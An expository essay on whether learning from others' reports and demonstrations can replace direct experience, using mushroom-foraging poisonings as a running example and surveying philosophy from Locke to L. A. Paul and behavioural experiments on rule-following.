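# Whether learning from others' words and culture can replace direct experience

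## What it would take for reports to replace experience

A learner can learn from direct experience, by sensing and acting for itself and meeting the consequences, or from social transmission, which is what others say, write, show or leave behind. Psychologists make a similar distinction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts social learning, through observing or interacting with other people, with individual learning, such as exploring one's physical surroundings alone. Philosophers of knowledge have long asked whether social transmission can fully replace direct experience. It is now a practical question for engineers too, because language models learn largely from human writing and many robots learn from recordings of human movement.

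Mushroom foraging is a useful first case because mistakes can be dangerous. A novice who wants to know which mushrooms are good to eat can try some, watch what an experienced forager picks, or ask. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) begins with the same choice. Eating the mushrooms is direct experience. Watching the forager gives her a demonstration, an action that a learner sees, or reads a record of, without performing it. Asking gives her a report, a statement by another agent that something is so. Philosophers call this testimony. In the basic case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, one person says that p, and another believes that p.

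### Tasting, watching and being told

Eating mushrooms is an unreliable way to learn which ones are safe. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 suspected poisonings in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026. Four of the patients died and three needed liver transplants. The poisons responsible, amatoxins, often produce no symptoms until more than six hours after the meal, and the San Francisco Department of Public Health warns that the dangerous species taste and look like edible ones, so people get no warning while eating them. Many of the patients had foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. One 49-year-old man who died had relied on his experience of eating similar mushrooms in Mexico, which did not apply in California.

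Trusting other people can also go wrong. *Amanita phalloides Mushroom Poisonings* (Vo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) describes a woman who grilled mushrooms that a stranger had picked and given to her. All five people at the meal fell ill, and her 18-month-old daughter needed a liver transplant. Giving someone mushrooms for dinner is in effect a report that they are edible. Phone apps now make such reports too, and poison control centres traced some mix-ups partly to apps that had misidentified the mushrooms, according to the French government notice *Mushroom picking* (Service-Public, 2026).

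Watching has a different weakness. The novice sees the expert leave a mushroom in the ground, but not why. It might be poisonous, too old, or just bland. In the experiment in *Show or Tell?* (2020), some people taught by demonstration and others by chat. When teacher and learner no longer shared a critical piece of visual information, the demonstrators taught much as before, while those using chat changed their language a great deal. The paper takes this to mean that demonstration is robust but unspecific, and that language is more precise when it works.

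A deliberate demonstration can also convey more than an action someone happens to observe. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, either to complete the task or to show someone else how it worked. Those showing the task revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing it, and stepped on a greater variety of safe tiles. These detours add unnecessary steps to the task but help a watcher see which tiles are harmless. Recordings of an expert teaching a task therefore differ from recordings of an expert doing it.

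### How one sentence covers many meals

In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues imagine a forager who is told, "Never touch the red ones with white spots; they're deadly." Even a novice can see these features, and the warning covers every mushroom that has them, including those that have not yet grown. "Leave that one" would have covered only one mushroom. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* calls the first kind of advice a description and the second an instruction. It finds that speakers prefer instructions when they have one situation in view and descriptions when they have many. People showed the same pattern when teaching in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), where participants helped tourists choose mushrooms. Of the 99 participants whose messages the researchers counted, 93 used both forms at least once, and nearly everyone shifted further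 towards descriptions as the tourist had more situations ahead.

A description can even teach people about encounters that nobody survives. Someone who dies from eating a poisonous mushroom can't use the lesson, but the people who witness the death can, and so can doctors who compare patients' last meals. The Californian authorities turned their cases into posters in several languages, with pictures of the poisonous species beside the edible ones, so readers can learn from dozens of poisonings without being poisoned themselves.

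Reports can warn people about dangers they have never experienced, but this also makes mistaken reports hard to correct. A novice might be told that red mushrooms with white spots are deadly. This description best fits the fly agaric, which many books list as deadly. It is toxic, but it contains no amatoxins and, with modern treatment, very rarely kills anyone. The advice also leaves out the more dangerous death cap, which causes most fatal mushroom poisonings and usually has a greenish or bronze cap. A novice who follows the advice will sensibly avoid fly agarics, and so will never come across the evidence that it exaggerates their danger.

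A learner must also be able to identify what a sentence describes. In their conference slides, Colas and colleagues add a second warning, that orange mushrooms with separate gills are toxic and are not chanterelles. A novice who has never looked under a mushroom's cap can repeat this warning word for word and still pick the toxic ones. She lacks grounding for the word "gills", which is the link, formed through sensing or acting, between a word and what it stands for.

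### One learner and a whole population

If the novice never tastes an unfamiliar mushroom and relies entirely on a good guidebook, she may eat well and safely for decades. But if everybody did the same, the people who write guidebooks would have no direct experience of those mushrooms either. Even if each learner could manage without direct experience of a subject, it would not follow that a whole population could. In the same way, each of a hundred people can live on borrowed money, but not if they can borrow only from one another.

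According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, testimony relies on other sources of warrant, such as perception and memory, but they do not rely on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes a stronger claim to Michael Dummett, Paul Faulkner, Elizabeth Fricker and Tyler Burge, that the last hearer in a chain of reports knows something only if the first speaker knew it in some way other than by report. Others dispute whether the first speaker must strictly *know* it, but the chain must still begin with someone who had access to something besides other people's reports.

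The original source of a report need not be sensory experience. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by reasoning, and others could then take his word for it or check the proof. But reasoning alone could not have revealed what a death cap does to the liver, so reports about the mushroom have to trace back to someone who ate one or studied it in a laboratory.

A population also needs new experience because the world changes after reports are made. Death caps are native to Europe, and Brandecker and colleagues note that they probably reached the United States in contaminated soil. Foraging advice that was accurate before they arrived could have become deadly afterwards. Service-Public also cautions that poisonous mushrooms can grow in the same spot where a forager picked edible ones in another year.

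Not every member of a population has to repeat the work. Colas and colleagues observe that social learning spreads the burden of exploration across people. A few take the risks, and the rest inherit what they found. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture when the inherited knowledge improves over generations, beyond what one individual could have discovered. If too few people explore, the whole population suffers, but the answer for one learner isn't enough to determine how many are needed.

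### Five things a learner might gain

"Can reports replace experience?" has no single answer, because experience gives a learner several different things. At least five need separate tests.

Facts are the easiest to pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as uncontroversial that a friend's word can justify you in believing that a taco truck is open, but as much less clear that it can justify you in believing that the truck's mural is beautiful. We can test whether the forager has gained a fact by asking her a question that she could not answer by guessing. A correct answer shows that she has a true belief, which is perhaps less than knowledge. In the *Meno*, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, Plato describes a travel guide who has the right opinion about the road but does not know it, and asks whether travellers need anything more from him. They probably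 don't if they only want to reach the end of the road. The difference between true belief and knowledge shows when somebody challenges the belief or when the road has moved.

A learner can know many facts about things and still not know how they relate, such as which mushrooms resemble each other, which things grow near each other, and how one kind differs from another. A death cap looks more like an edible paddy straw mushroom than like a fly agaric, and that resemblance has led to several poisonings. Researchers usually test knowledge of such relations by repeatedly giving the learner three items and asking which is the odd one out. They use the answers to build a map of similarities, then compare it with the map of people who have handled the things themselves. The comparison is valid only if no one has told the learner the similarities outright, because otherwise the answers could simply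 be remembered facts.

Knowing what an intervention would do, that is, what would follow from setting a variable oneself instead of only observing it, is harder. Suppose that in one village boiled mushroom meals poison 2 people in a thousand and fried ones poison 20, but only because the households that boil also have an expert check their harvest. If every household now boils and nothing else changes, the poisonings continue, because boiling does not make these mushrooms safe. A learner who has only records of who boiled, who fried and who fell ill can easily conclude that boiling protects people, and mistakes of this kind are common. A report can supply the right answer, as the health department's warning about boiling does, so the learner should be tested on changes that no one has described to her. If she has heard that the poison runs all through the flesh and withstands heat, she should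 be able to work out for herself that peeling the cap will not help.

Know-how is the ability to do something, as opposed to knowledge of facts about it. The forager can show she has it only by going into a wood, preferably one she has never seen and in poor light, and coming back with the right mushrooms, not by passing a written exam. An expert who picks without error may be unable to explain how she does it, but she still has the know-how.

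Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what it is like to have an experience, here the taste of a chanterelle. The philosophers' standard case is Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. There is no agreed test for whether someone has gained this kind of knowledge. One could blindfold the forager and see whether she recognises her first chanterelle when she tastes it among other mushrooms. But she might succeed by matching it to a description ("a faint smell of apricots"), and someone who has eaten chanterelles for years might fail because of a head cold. The result would therefore be only weak evidence of whether a person has phenomenal knowledge.

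The apricot example shows a difficulty with all five tests. A forager who has only heard about chanterelles has still smelled apricots, handled other mushrooms and been sick after a bad meal. People who learn about something only from reports still draw on a lifetime of experience of other things. A text-trained model, meaning a language model trained only on written language, has no such experience. So when a person passes these tests, it shows that reports can replace experience of one subject for someone with plenty of experience of others, but not whether they could replace experience altogether.

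### Replacing, speeding up and making safer

An adviser's reports would replace experience only if a novice who had them, but had never gone out to pick mushrooms, could fill a basket with edible ones as reliably as a novice who had learned on her own over thirty outings. If the reports cut the number of outings she needs to ten, they have made her learning faster. If she still needs thirty but never poisons herself, they have made it safer. In both cases she still needs experience to learn.

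The three are easy to confuse in published results, because an experiment that adds advice to practice can measure the first two but not the third. Colas and colleagues' experiment with written advice for video games, for instance, compared players who had only their own experience with players who had both experience and advice. To measure replacement, an experimenter needs a group that has the reports but no practice, a group that has practised, and a test hard enough to reveal any difference between them. The result can also depend on what is being learned. The adviser might replace experience for facts about poisons but only speed up learning to spot a chanterelle under wet leaves.

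### Three ways of learning, in small examples

Bayes' rule describes how a degree of belief should change with new evidence. One multiplies the old belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Say the forager thinks an unfamiliar kind of mushroom has a 10 per cent chance of being poisonous. An acquaintance tells her it is. She knows from past conversations that he calls 90 per cent of poisonous kinds poisonous, and also 20 per cent of harmless ones. The products are 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for "poisonous" and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for "harmless", so her belief that the kind is poisonous should rise to 0.09 / 0.27, or one in three. Later she sees somebody eat one and stay well for days. If that would happen one time in ten with a poisonous kind and every time with a harmless one, her belief should drop to about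 5 per cent.

The report and the observation entered the sum in exactly the same way. Colas and colleagues write the rule for a learner who has both:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

Here T is a candidate world model, a learner's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the results of actions. E is the learner's own experience, L is the language it has received, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(T) is how strongly the learner believed T beforehand. The middle term, P(L | T), is the probability that a speaker would say those words if T were true, so it has to account for the speaker's honesty and competence. An acquaintance who calls every mushroom poisonous doesn't change her belief. Two acquaintances who read the same guidebook should count as one source. If she treats them as independent, her belief rises from one in three to 69 per cent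 without any new evidence.

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded actions. For example, a system could be trained on a thousand records of an expert forager's decisions, each listing a mushroom's colour, gills and surroundings and whether the expert picked it. The system adjusts until it can predict the expert's choice from the description. It can become very good at this without any information about which mushrooms are poisonous, because the records include the expert's choices but not their consequences. If the expert never walked under pine trees, the records don't show what to do there, and the system will apply whatever pattern it learned elsewhere.

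Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding the results of its own actions. The system picks a mushroom and receives a number, say +1 for a good meal and −100 for a poisoning. It keeps a running estimate of what each kind of choice is worth, and after every result it moves that estimate slightly towards the number it received, for example by a tenth of the difference. If the estimate for orange mushrooms starts at zero, two good meals raise it to 0.1 and then to 0.19. One poisoning then lowers it to about −9.8, and the system will mostly avoid orange mushrooms after that. It learned this without an expert or records, but it had to be poisoned once. In a simulation the poisoning does no harm, because the engineer can start the run again.

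## What philosophers thought a description leaves out (1690–2014)

### Locke's blind man and Hume's missing shade

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke described a studious blind man who consulted books and friends about colour until he believed he knew what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what scarlet was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought the man still had no idea of scarlet and that no book could have given him one.

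Locke reasoned that a definition explains one word with several others, each of which supplies part of the meaning. He believed that complex ideas, such as that of a statue, consist of simple ones, such as a single colour or taste. A simple idea has no parts for the other words to supply, so a person can get it only through the senses. Explaining what causes the sensation does not help either. Some of Locke's contemporaries held that light was a stream of tiny globules striking the eye. Even if they were right, Locke wrote, a blind man who heard this would have no more idea of light than if he had heard that fairies spent all day hitting tennis balls at people's foreheads.

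Locke still thought descriptions could teach a great deal. Someone who knows the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what one is from its shape, size, position and order of colours. A blind man can understand the word "statue", because he knows shapes by touch, but not "picture". Much of what people want to learn from reports is, like the rainbow, a new arrangement of familiar things. He thought someone could even get a partial idea of pineapple's flavour by hearing which familiar tastes it resembles. If the blind man who compared scarlet to a trumpet meant that it stands out among colours as a trumpet does among instruments, he had learned something about how colours relate, though he still lacked the sensation. Psychologists have since found that blind people know a good deal about such relations.

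David Hume, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that "all our simple ideas in their first appearance are deriv'd from simple impressions", a rule philosophers now call the copy principle. He used "impressions" for sensations and emotions as people first feel them, and "ideas" for the fainter images of them in thought. He pointed out that he would give a child the idea of scarlet or sweetness by presenting something scarlet or sweet. People born blind or deaf, he added, lack the ideas that sight or hearing would have given them. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce a simple idea without a matching impression.

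Hume then gave a counterexample himself. He described a man who has been able to see for thirty years and knows every colour except one shade of blue. If someone lays out all the other blues from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a bigger jump where the missing shade belongs. Hume thought the man could fill the gap from his own imagination. He had no experiment to support this, only his belief that few people would disagree.

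This gives description a larger role than Hume admitted. If the shades are numbered from 1 to 10 and the man has never seen number 6, then on Hume's view a friend who says "halfway between 5 and 7" has told him all he needs to imagine it. Hume thought the case too unusual to change the rule, but tastes, smells and sounds have close neighbours too, so it is not obviously unusual. A description might supply a missing experience wherever the learner has had the neighbouring ones. It would not help Locke's blind man, who has never seen 5 or 7. Hume also left open how large a gap imagination can cross. One missing blue seems manageable, but someone who had seen only blues and had to imagine orange would be little better off than the blind man.

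### Whether speakers have to earn a hearer's trust

A learner can understand a report perfectly and still have no reason to believe it. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that people believe witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. A hearer should therefore be suspicious when the event is unlike anything she has known, or when witnesses are few, contradict each other, stand to gain, or speak too hesitantly or too insistently. For example, Hume thought an Indian prince reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost, because nothing in his experience resembled it. So people with narrow experience can have good reason to reject true reports, even though they have the most to learn from them.

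Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary, disagreed. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he argued that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. He reasoned that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but children believe what people tell them until they meet with deceit. Reid also thought that nobody could learn a language without first assuming that speakers use words consistently. A promise to speak honestly would not help, because the listener would have to trust the words of the promise.

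Philosophers still divide along these lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "reductionists", who follow Hume in requiring a hearer to have reasons for thinking a speaker reliable, reasons that can't themselves rest on other reports. "Non-reductionists" follow Reid and hold that she may believe what she hears unless she has grounds for doubt. The reductionist requirement is hard to meet, because hardly anyone has personally checked enough history or medicine to know that reports about them are generally sound, and checking one speaker by asking another is circular. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel also seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows nothing about him. Against the non-reductionists, critics imagine someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to record that tigers have eaten some of their friends.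 The finder has no particular grounds for doubt, but it would be odd to believe what it says.

Reid's point about children explains how trust begins but does not show that it is justified. Elizabeth Fricker proposes a compromise in which young children may believe what they are told by default, but adults need reasons. The dispute affects when a learner needs direct experience. If Hume is right, a learner needs some experience, though perhaps not much, before learning facts from others, because someone who had never compared any report with the world would have no good reason to believe one. If Reid is right, a learner can begin with reports alone and later use experience to find out which are false.

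### Russell on reaching past one's own experience

Bertrand Russell asked how people can think about things they have never encountered. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912), he used "acquaintance" for direct awareness without inference, such as a person's awareness of a colour in front of her, a remembered sound or her own hunger. He also included awareness of general notions such as whiteness and brotherhood. A person knows other things only by description, as "the so-and-so". She can know that the man in the iron mask existed, and many other truths about him, without knowing who he was.

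Russell's main example was Otto von Bismarck. If people can be directly acquainted with themselves, Bismarck knew himself that way. His friends knew him through how he looked and sounded, and later readers may think of him only as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. They can still discuss the same man because each of their descriptions fits only him. Russell thought description mattered chiefly because it "enables us to pass beyond the limits of our private experience".

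Russell held that anything a person understands must consist entirely of elements with which she is acquainted. In his example, a description of Bismarck, the word "German" might bring to mind a trip to Germany or a shape on a map. Her evidence that Bismarck was an astute diplomat is usually something she has heard or read, and she was at least acquainted with those sounds or marks. Descriptions can therefore teach her a great deal about things she has never experienced, but they have to connect with her own experience somewhere. Russell's main defence was that nobody could make a judgement without knowing what it was about. He put off answering the objections. Philosophers still argue about how much of this experience has to be sensory, and David Chalmers, for example, has defended the possibility of thinkers without senses.

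Because Russell thought we can be acquainted with general notions, his theory allows a blind learner to understand more about colour than Locke's story suggests. If she is acquainted with the relation of lying between two things, she could presumably understand that orange lies between red and yellow. But Russell also held that someone who sees a colour knows it completely, and that learning further truths about it doesn't improve their knowledge of the colour itself. By the same reasoning, the blind learner could learn truths about orange all her life without becoming acquainted with it.

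### Ryle on knowing how

Reid had also written that children acquire habits of perception by handling everything within reach, and that these habits are more important than anything adults can teach them. He admired the ancient inhabitants of the Balearic Islands, who taught archery by hanging their children's dinner from a thread and leaving them to shoot it down.

Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) gave a general account of the difference between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it. He argued that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever just by being told to him. His book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) applies this to teaching: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*).

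Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required a person to consult some truth first, she could consult it well or badly, for instance by choosing a maxim that suits the situation or one that doesn't. To do this well, she would have to consult another truth, and so on forever. Ryle adapted a classroom version from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another statement, that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and more statements won't help her because she can't use the ones she has.

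Carl Ginet objected that people often act on what they know without first thinking about it. Someone leaving a room, for example, turns the doorknob because she knows this will open the door. If he is right, the regress argument shows only that knowledge can guide action without prior thought, and know-how might still be knowledge of facts.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended that view in *Knowing How* (2001). "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" resembles "Hannah knows where to find a newspaper", which means that she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. According to Bzdak's summary of their analysis in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (2008), Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

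That last condition deals with cases like this one. An instructor points at a swimmer and says, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her and now knows a fact about how he could swim, but he may still be unable to swim. According to Stanley and Williamson, he knows the fact only as an observer and not in the practical way. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and others object that the "practical way" of knowing a fact is just know-how under another name. Defenders of Ryle add, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, that the regress starts again, because a person could think of a fact in the right way or the wrong way.

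For someone learning from reports, the two sides differ less than they seem to. In an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Ted Poston points out that Mark can teach John that Turin is in northern Italy simply by telling him, but can't make John a swimmer by telling him how he could swim. Stanley and Williamson's defenders can reply that words fail to convey some factual knowledge too. For example, an eyewitness to a murder knows about it in a way that someone who only hears about it from a prosecutor does not. This reply may save their theory, but it requires accepting that a report can leave out the practical part.

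Yet people do learn some skills from manuals. Yuri Cath describes a man who knows almost nothing about light fixtures but reads correct instructions for changing a bulb, and thinks the man then knows how to do it. Carlotta Pavese's version of the factual view suggests why this is easier to learn from instructions than swimming. She compares a practical way of thinking about a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into steps that the system can already carry out. The man can already grip and turn things, so the instructions only have to put these movements in order. Someone who has never been in water lacks some of the basic movements needed to swim. Like Locke's description of the rainbow, the instructions for changing a bulb combine things the learner already has.

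Practice can also improve a skill without leaving any memory of the practice. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events. He still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. But he didn't remember what the task was, so somebody had to explain it to him again in words before each trial.

### What Mary learns when she first sees red

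Locke wrote that a child who saw only black and white until adulthood would have no more idea of scarlet than someone who has never tasted an oyster has of its flavour. Frank Jackson's Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour, is such a person with a complete scientific education. She learns from black-and-white books and television. Jackson presented the argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) and returned to it in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986). It runs:

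1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees something red, she learns a fact about colour vision that she did not know.
3. Therefore, some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Jackson argued against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, though he later abandoned his argument's conclusion. His example could also support a much weaker claim about written reports. If Mary has read every truth about colour that anyone could write down, and seeing red still gives her something new, then reading can't give everything that experience gives. A physicalist can accept this, because reading everything about digestion doesn't feed anyone either, and that doesn't mean digestion isn't physical.

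Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything when she first saw color. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagined her captors trying to trick her with a bright blue banana. Mary spots the trick at once because she knows exactly how blue and yellow objects would affect her nervous system. If he is right, a complete enough set of reports could replace seeing red. But no actual reader knows nearly that much, so we can learn little from his reply about what an ordinary person could get from books.

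Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis accepted that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. According to Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988), she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red. Her books could then contain every fact about red and still not give her these abilities, just as a manual can describe swimming without making its reader able to swim. Lewis thought lessons were not enough, but he allowed that brain surgery might, in principle, produce the same abilities without the experience of seeing red.

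Earl Conee, in *Phenomenal Knowledge* (1994), argued that these abilities are neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing what an experience is like. Someone with no visual imagination can know what red is like while looking at a ripe tomato. Conee also imagined a woman, Martha, who is very good at picturing shades between ones she has seen. She hears that cherry red lies midway between two reds she knows, so she is able to imagine it. Conee argued that she still doesn't know what cherry red is like until she actually imagines it. Martha is in almost the same position as Hume's man with the missing blue, except that someone has told her where the missing shade lies.

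Conee's own answer was that Mary becomes acquainted with a quality about which she already knew all the facts. Similarly, someone could know every fact about Paris without having been there. If that is right, reports could contain all the information and still leave something out, and factual questions might not reveal what was missing. Jackson's original argument implies that Mary's books lack a fact, while Lewis and Nemirow's reply implies that she lacks a skill, which one could try to test by handing her unlabelled coloured cards. All three accounts rely on judgement, not experimental evidence, that Mary would gain something, and Dennett is right that it is hard to imagine knowing *everything* about colour.

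### Knowing why and understanding why

Some philosophers think that reports can also fail to convey understanding, even when no new sensation or movement is involved. Linda Zagzebski, in *On Epistemology* (2009), argued that people can't pass on understanding the way they might pass on knowledge. A good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. Alison Hills made a similar argument about ethics in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her example is Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend says so. Hills argued that Eleanor may know that it is wrong but doesn't understand why. Someone who understands can explain the reason in her own words and draw the right conclusion in similar cases.

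A case outside ethics makes the claim easier to test. A new road worker hears from an engineer that salt clears ice from roads because it lowers the freezing point of water. She believes him and can repeat the explanation. But if she has only memorised it, she may not know whether sugar or sand would melt ice, or whether salt would work at −30°C. She would then fail Hills's test, even though she knows why salt works in the sense that she can state the correct reason.

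Next, the engineer explains the mechanism. Water molecules are always leaving the ice while others freeze back onto it. Dissolved particles slow the refreezing, so the ice loses more than it gains. In severe cold, too few molecules leave the ice for this to work. The worker can now infer that sugar should melt ice, that sand won't because it doesn't dissolve, and that salt may fail at −30°C. She has still learned only from reports and her own reasoning.

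This supports Zagzebski and Hills in that accepting the engineer's word was not enough, but it doesn't show that understanding requires direct experience of the subject. Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), replies that a speaker can pass on understanding when the explanation is easy enough for the hearer to grasp. Paulina Sliwa goes further in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), arguing that understanding why something is so is simply knowing why, so a hearer can gain it from a speaker like other knowledge. On her view the worker understood a little after the first explanation and more after the second. Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "understand". Whichever meaning they use, teachers have good reason to ask students about sugar and sand rather than have them repeat the explanation.

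### Choosing an experience one has never had

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), applied the problem of Mary to major decisions. Her opening example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and can also change what they care about.

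This creates a difficulty for a standard way of making decisions, which is to compare the expected values of the choices. A choice's expected value is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value to the person choosing. Paul argued that when the value depends on what the outcome would be like to live through, someone who has never experienced anything similar can't assign that value. Other people's reports don't solve this, because she can't tell whether she will react as they did. It is also unclear whether she should go by her present preferences or the ones she would have afterwards. Paul suggested basing the choice partly on whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like.

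Her critics reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Suppose that of ten people who resemble you in relevant ways, seven rate a new life at +10 compared with their old one and three rate it at −5. If you are equally likely to react like any of them, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is better than the 0 for staying as you are. Richard Pettigrew defends a method of this kind in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), in which a person treats her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, also argues that she can form reasonable expectations from evidence such as other people's reports. Elizabeth Harman adds that someone can learn from reliable testimony that an experience would be good for her even if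 she can't know what it is like.

Paul answers that someone who relies only on such figures is choosing her life as if from the outside, without regard to how it would feel to her. That is a fair objection if a good choice has to rest on imagining one's own future, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. A more practical worry is that the reports may be unreliable. The vampires all chose to become vampires, and the change may have altered what they value, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about what a reluctant human would gain. Parents who regret having children may be unwilling to say so. The critics' method also needs people who have already had the experience. The first deaf person to receive a cochlear implant, another of Paul's examples, could not ask anyone what it was like.

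## People who are told a rule and people who find it out (1966–2026)

### Skinner on rules and consequences

Philosophers mostly used imagined cases to compare reports with experience, but psychologists could give real people one or the other and observe what they did. Many of their experiments started from a distinction that the American psychologist B. F. Skinner drew in 1966. Suppose two people press a button slowly, one because slow pressing has earned her money and the other because someone told her to. Skinner called the first person's behaviour contingency-shaped and the second's rule-governed. A contingency is a link between an action and its consequences. He counted maxims, laws and scientific findings as rules too, and thought they let people act effectively without long experience of the consequences.

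Skinner expected people who were told a rule and people who learned it from experience to behave differently when something changed. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 6*, he discusses researchers who save time by telling volunteers how the equipment works. The volunteers may then behave like people who learned by using it, but "the controlling variables are different", so a drug might affect the two groups differently. Researchers can test this idea by telling some people the rule and letting others discover it, then changing the payoffs without telling anyone and seeing who adjusts.

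### Students who went on pressing slowly

*Instructional Influence on Human Performance* (Shimoff and Matthews, 1980) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Matthews, Shimoff, Catania and Sagvolden ran in 1977. Students worked in pairs. One student's earnings depended on how many times she pressed, so pressing faster earned her more. Each time she earned something, her partner's next press paid too. The partner therefore earned about the same amount at about the same times, but couldn't earn more by pressing faster.

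The researchers taught some pairs to press by rewarding closer and closer attempts, a method called shaping. In these pairs, the student who could earn more by pressing faster pressed considerably faster than her partner. Pairs who learned by watching a demonstration showed no consistent difference. The demonstration included no spoken instructions, so it seems that even watching someone can make a learner less responsive to her own results.

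Shimoff and Matthews then tested a rule that was true at first and later went out of date. Students tapped a telegraph key to earn points worth one cent each. Eight read that they had to press slowly and that "pressing too rapidly will not work", and watched an experimenter do it. Another six learned through shaping. At first a tap counted only if four seconds had passed since the last one, and each tap that counted had a one-in-four chance of earning a point. Later, usually halfway through the second session, the experimenters cut the wait to one second without telling the students. A student who kept tapping every four seconds would still earn about 4 cents a minute, while one who tapped every second could earn about 15.

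Four of the six students who had learned through shaping sped up within ten minutes. Three of the eight instructed students also sped up, but took longer to do so, and the other five never did. With so few students, chance could easily explain the difference in how many eventually sped up, but it is less likely to explain the difference in how soon they did. In a companion experiment, where going faster earned almost nothing extra, six of eleven students who had learned through shaping still sped up in the session when the rule lapsed, compared with three of ten instructed students.

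Some students may have kept pressing slowly because, like the forager who avoids fly agarics, they never came across the evidence against the advice. But this can't explain every case. Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981) report in *Uninstructed Human Responding* that, in experiments of the same design, instructed students typically stayed slow despite encountering the new payoffs. In another of Shimoff and Matthews's experiments, students wrote down their guesses about what earned points. They usually guessed correctly before they changed how they pressed, but they often kept pressing as before even after a correct guess.

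Even people who seem to be responding to payoffs may only be following an accurate rule. Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, had 55 students work under two alternating conditions. In one, every 18 presses earned a reward. In the other, a press earned a reward only after a six-second pause. The experimenters told some students to press quickly, slowly or both, and gave others no advice about speed. After two 32-minute sessions, the rewards stopped. Among the students who had varied their speed to suit the two conditions, only those whose pattern could not have come from the instructions adjusted to the change.

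Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, reviewed later research on whether people keep following outdated rules. They required at least ten people in each group, which would have excluded the experiment with fourteen students. Twenty studies addressed whether ordinary adults show the effect, and 11 of them compared instructed people with an uninstructed group. In all 11, the instructed people were more likely to keep doing what had earned rewards before the conditions changed. The reviewers still called the evidence preliminary, because none of these studies checked whether uninstructed people were following rules they had made up themselves. They also counted only the direction of each result, so their review does not show how large the effect is.

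Obedience may explain some of the effect. A student who thinks the experimenter wants her to press slowly may do so even if she suspects that pressing faster would earn more. Kissi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people are less likely to stick to an outdated rule when the experimenter is absent, or when abandoning it brings much larger rewards. In three experiments reported in *Instructions and schedules* (2023), people's response rates reflected their instructions, both while they were earning rewards and after the rewards stopped.

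### Advice that is wrong from the start

The students' rule had once been true, but in *Instructional Control of Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Bradley Doll and colleagues studied advice that was false from the start. People repeatedly chose between symbols with different chances of reward, after being told incorrectly that a certain symbol was the best or the worst. The advice kept influencing their choices even though their own results contradicted it.

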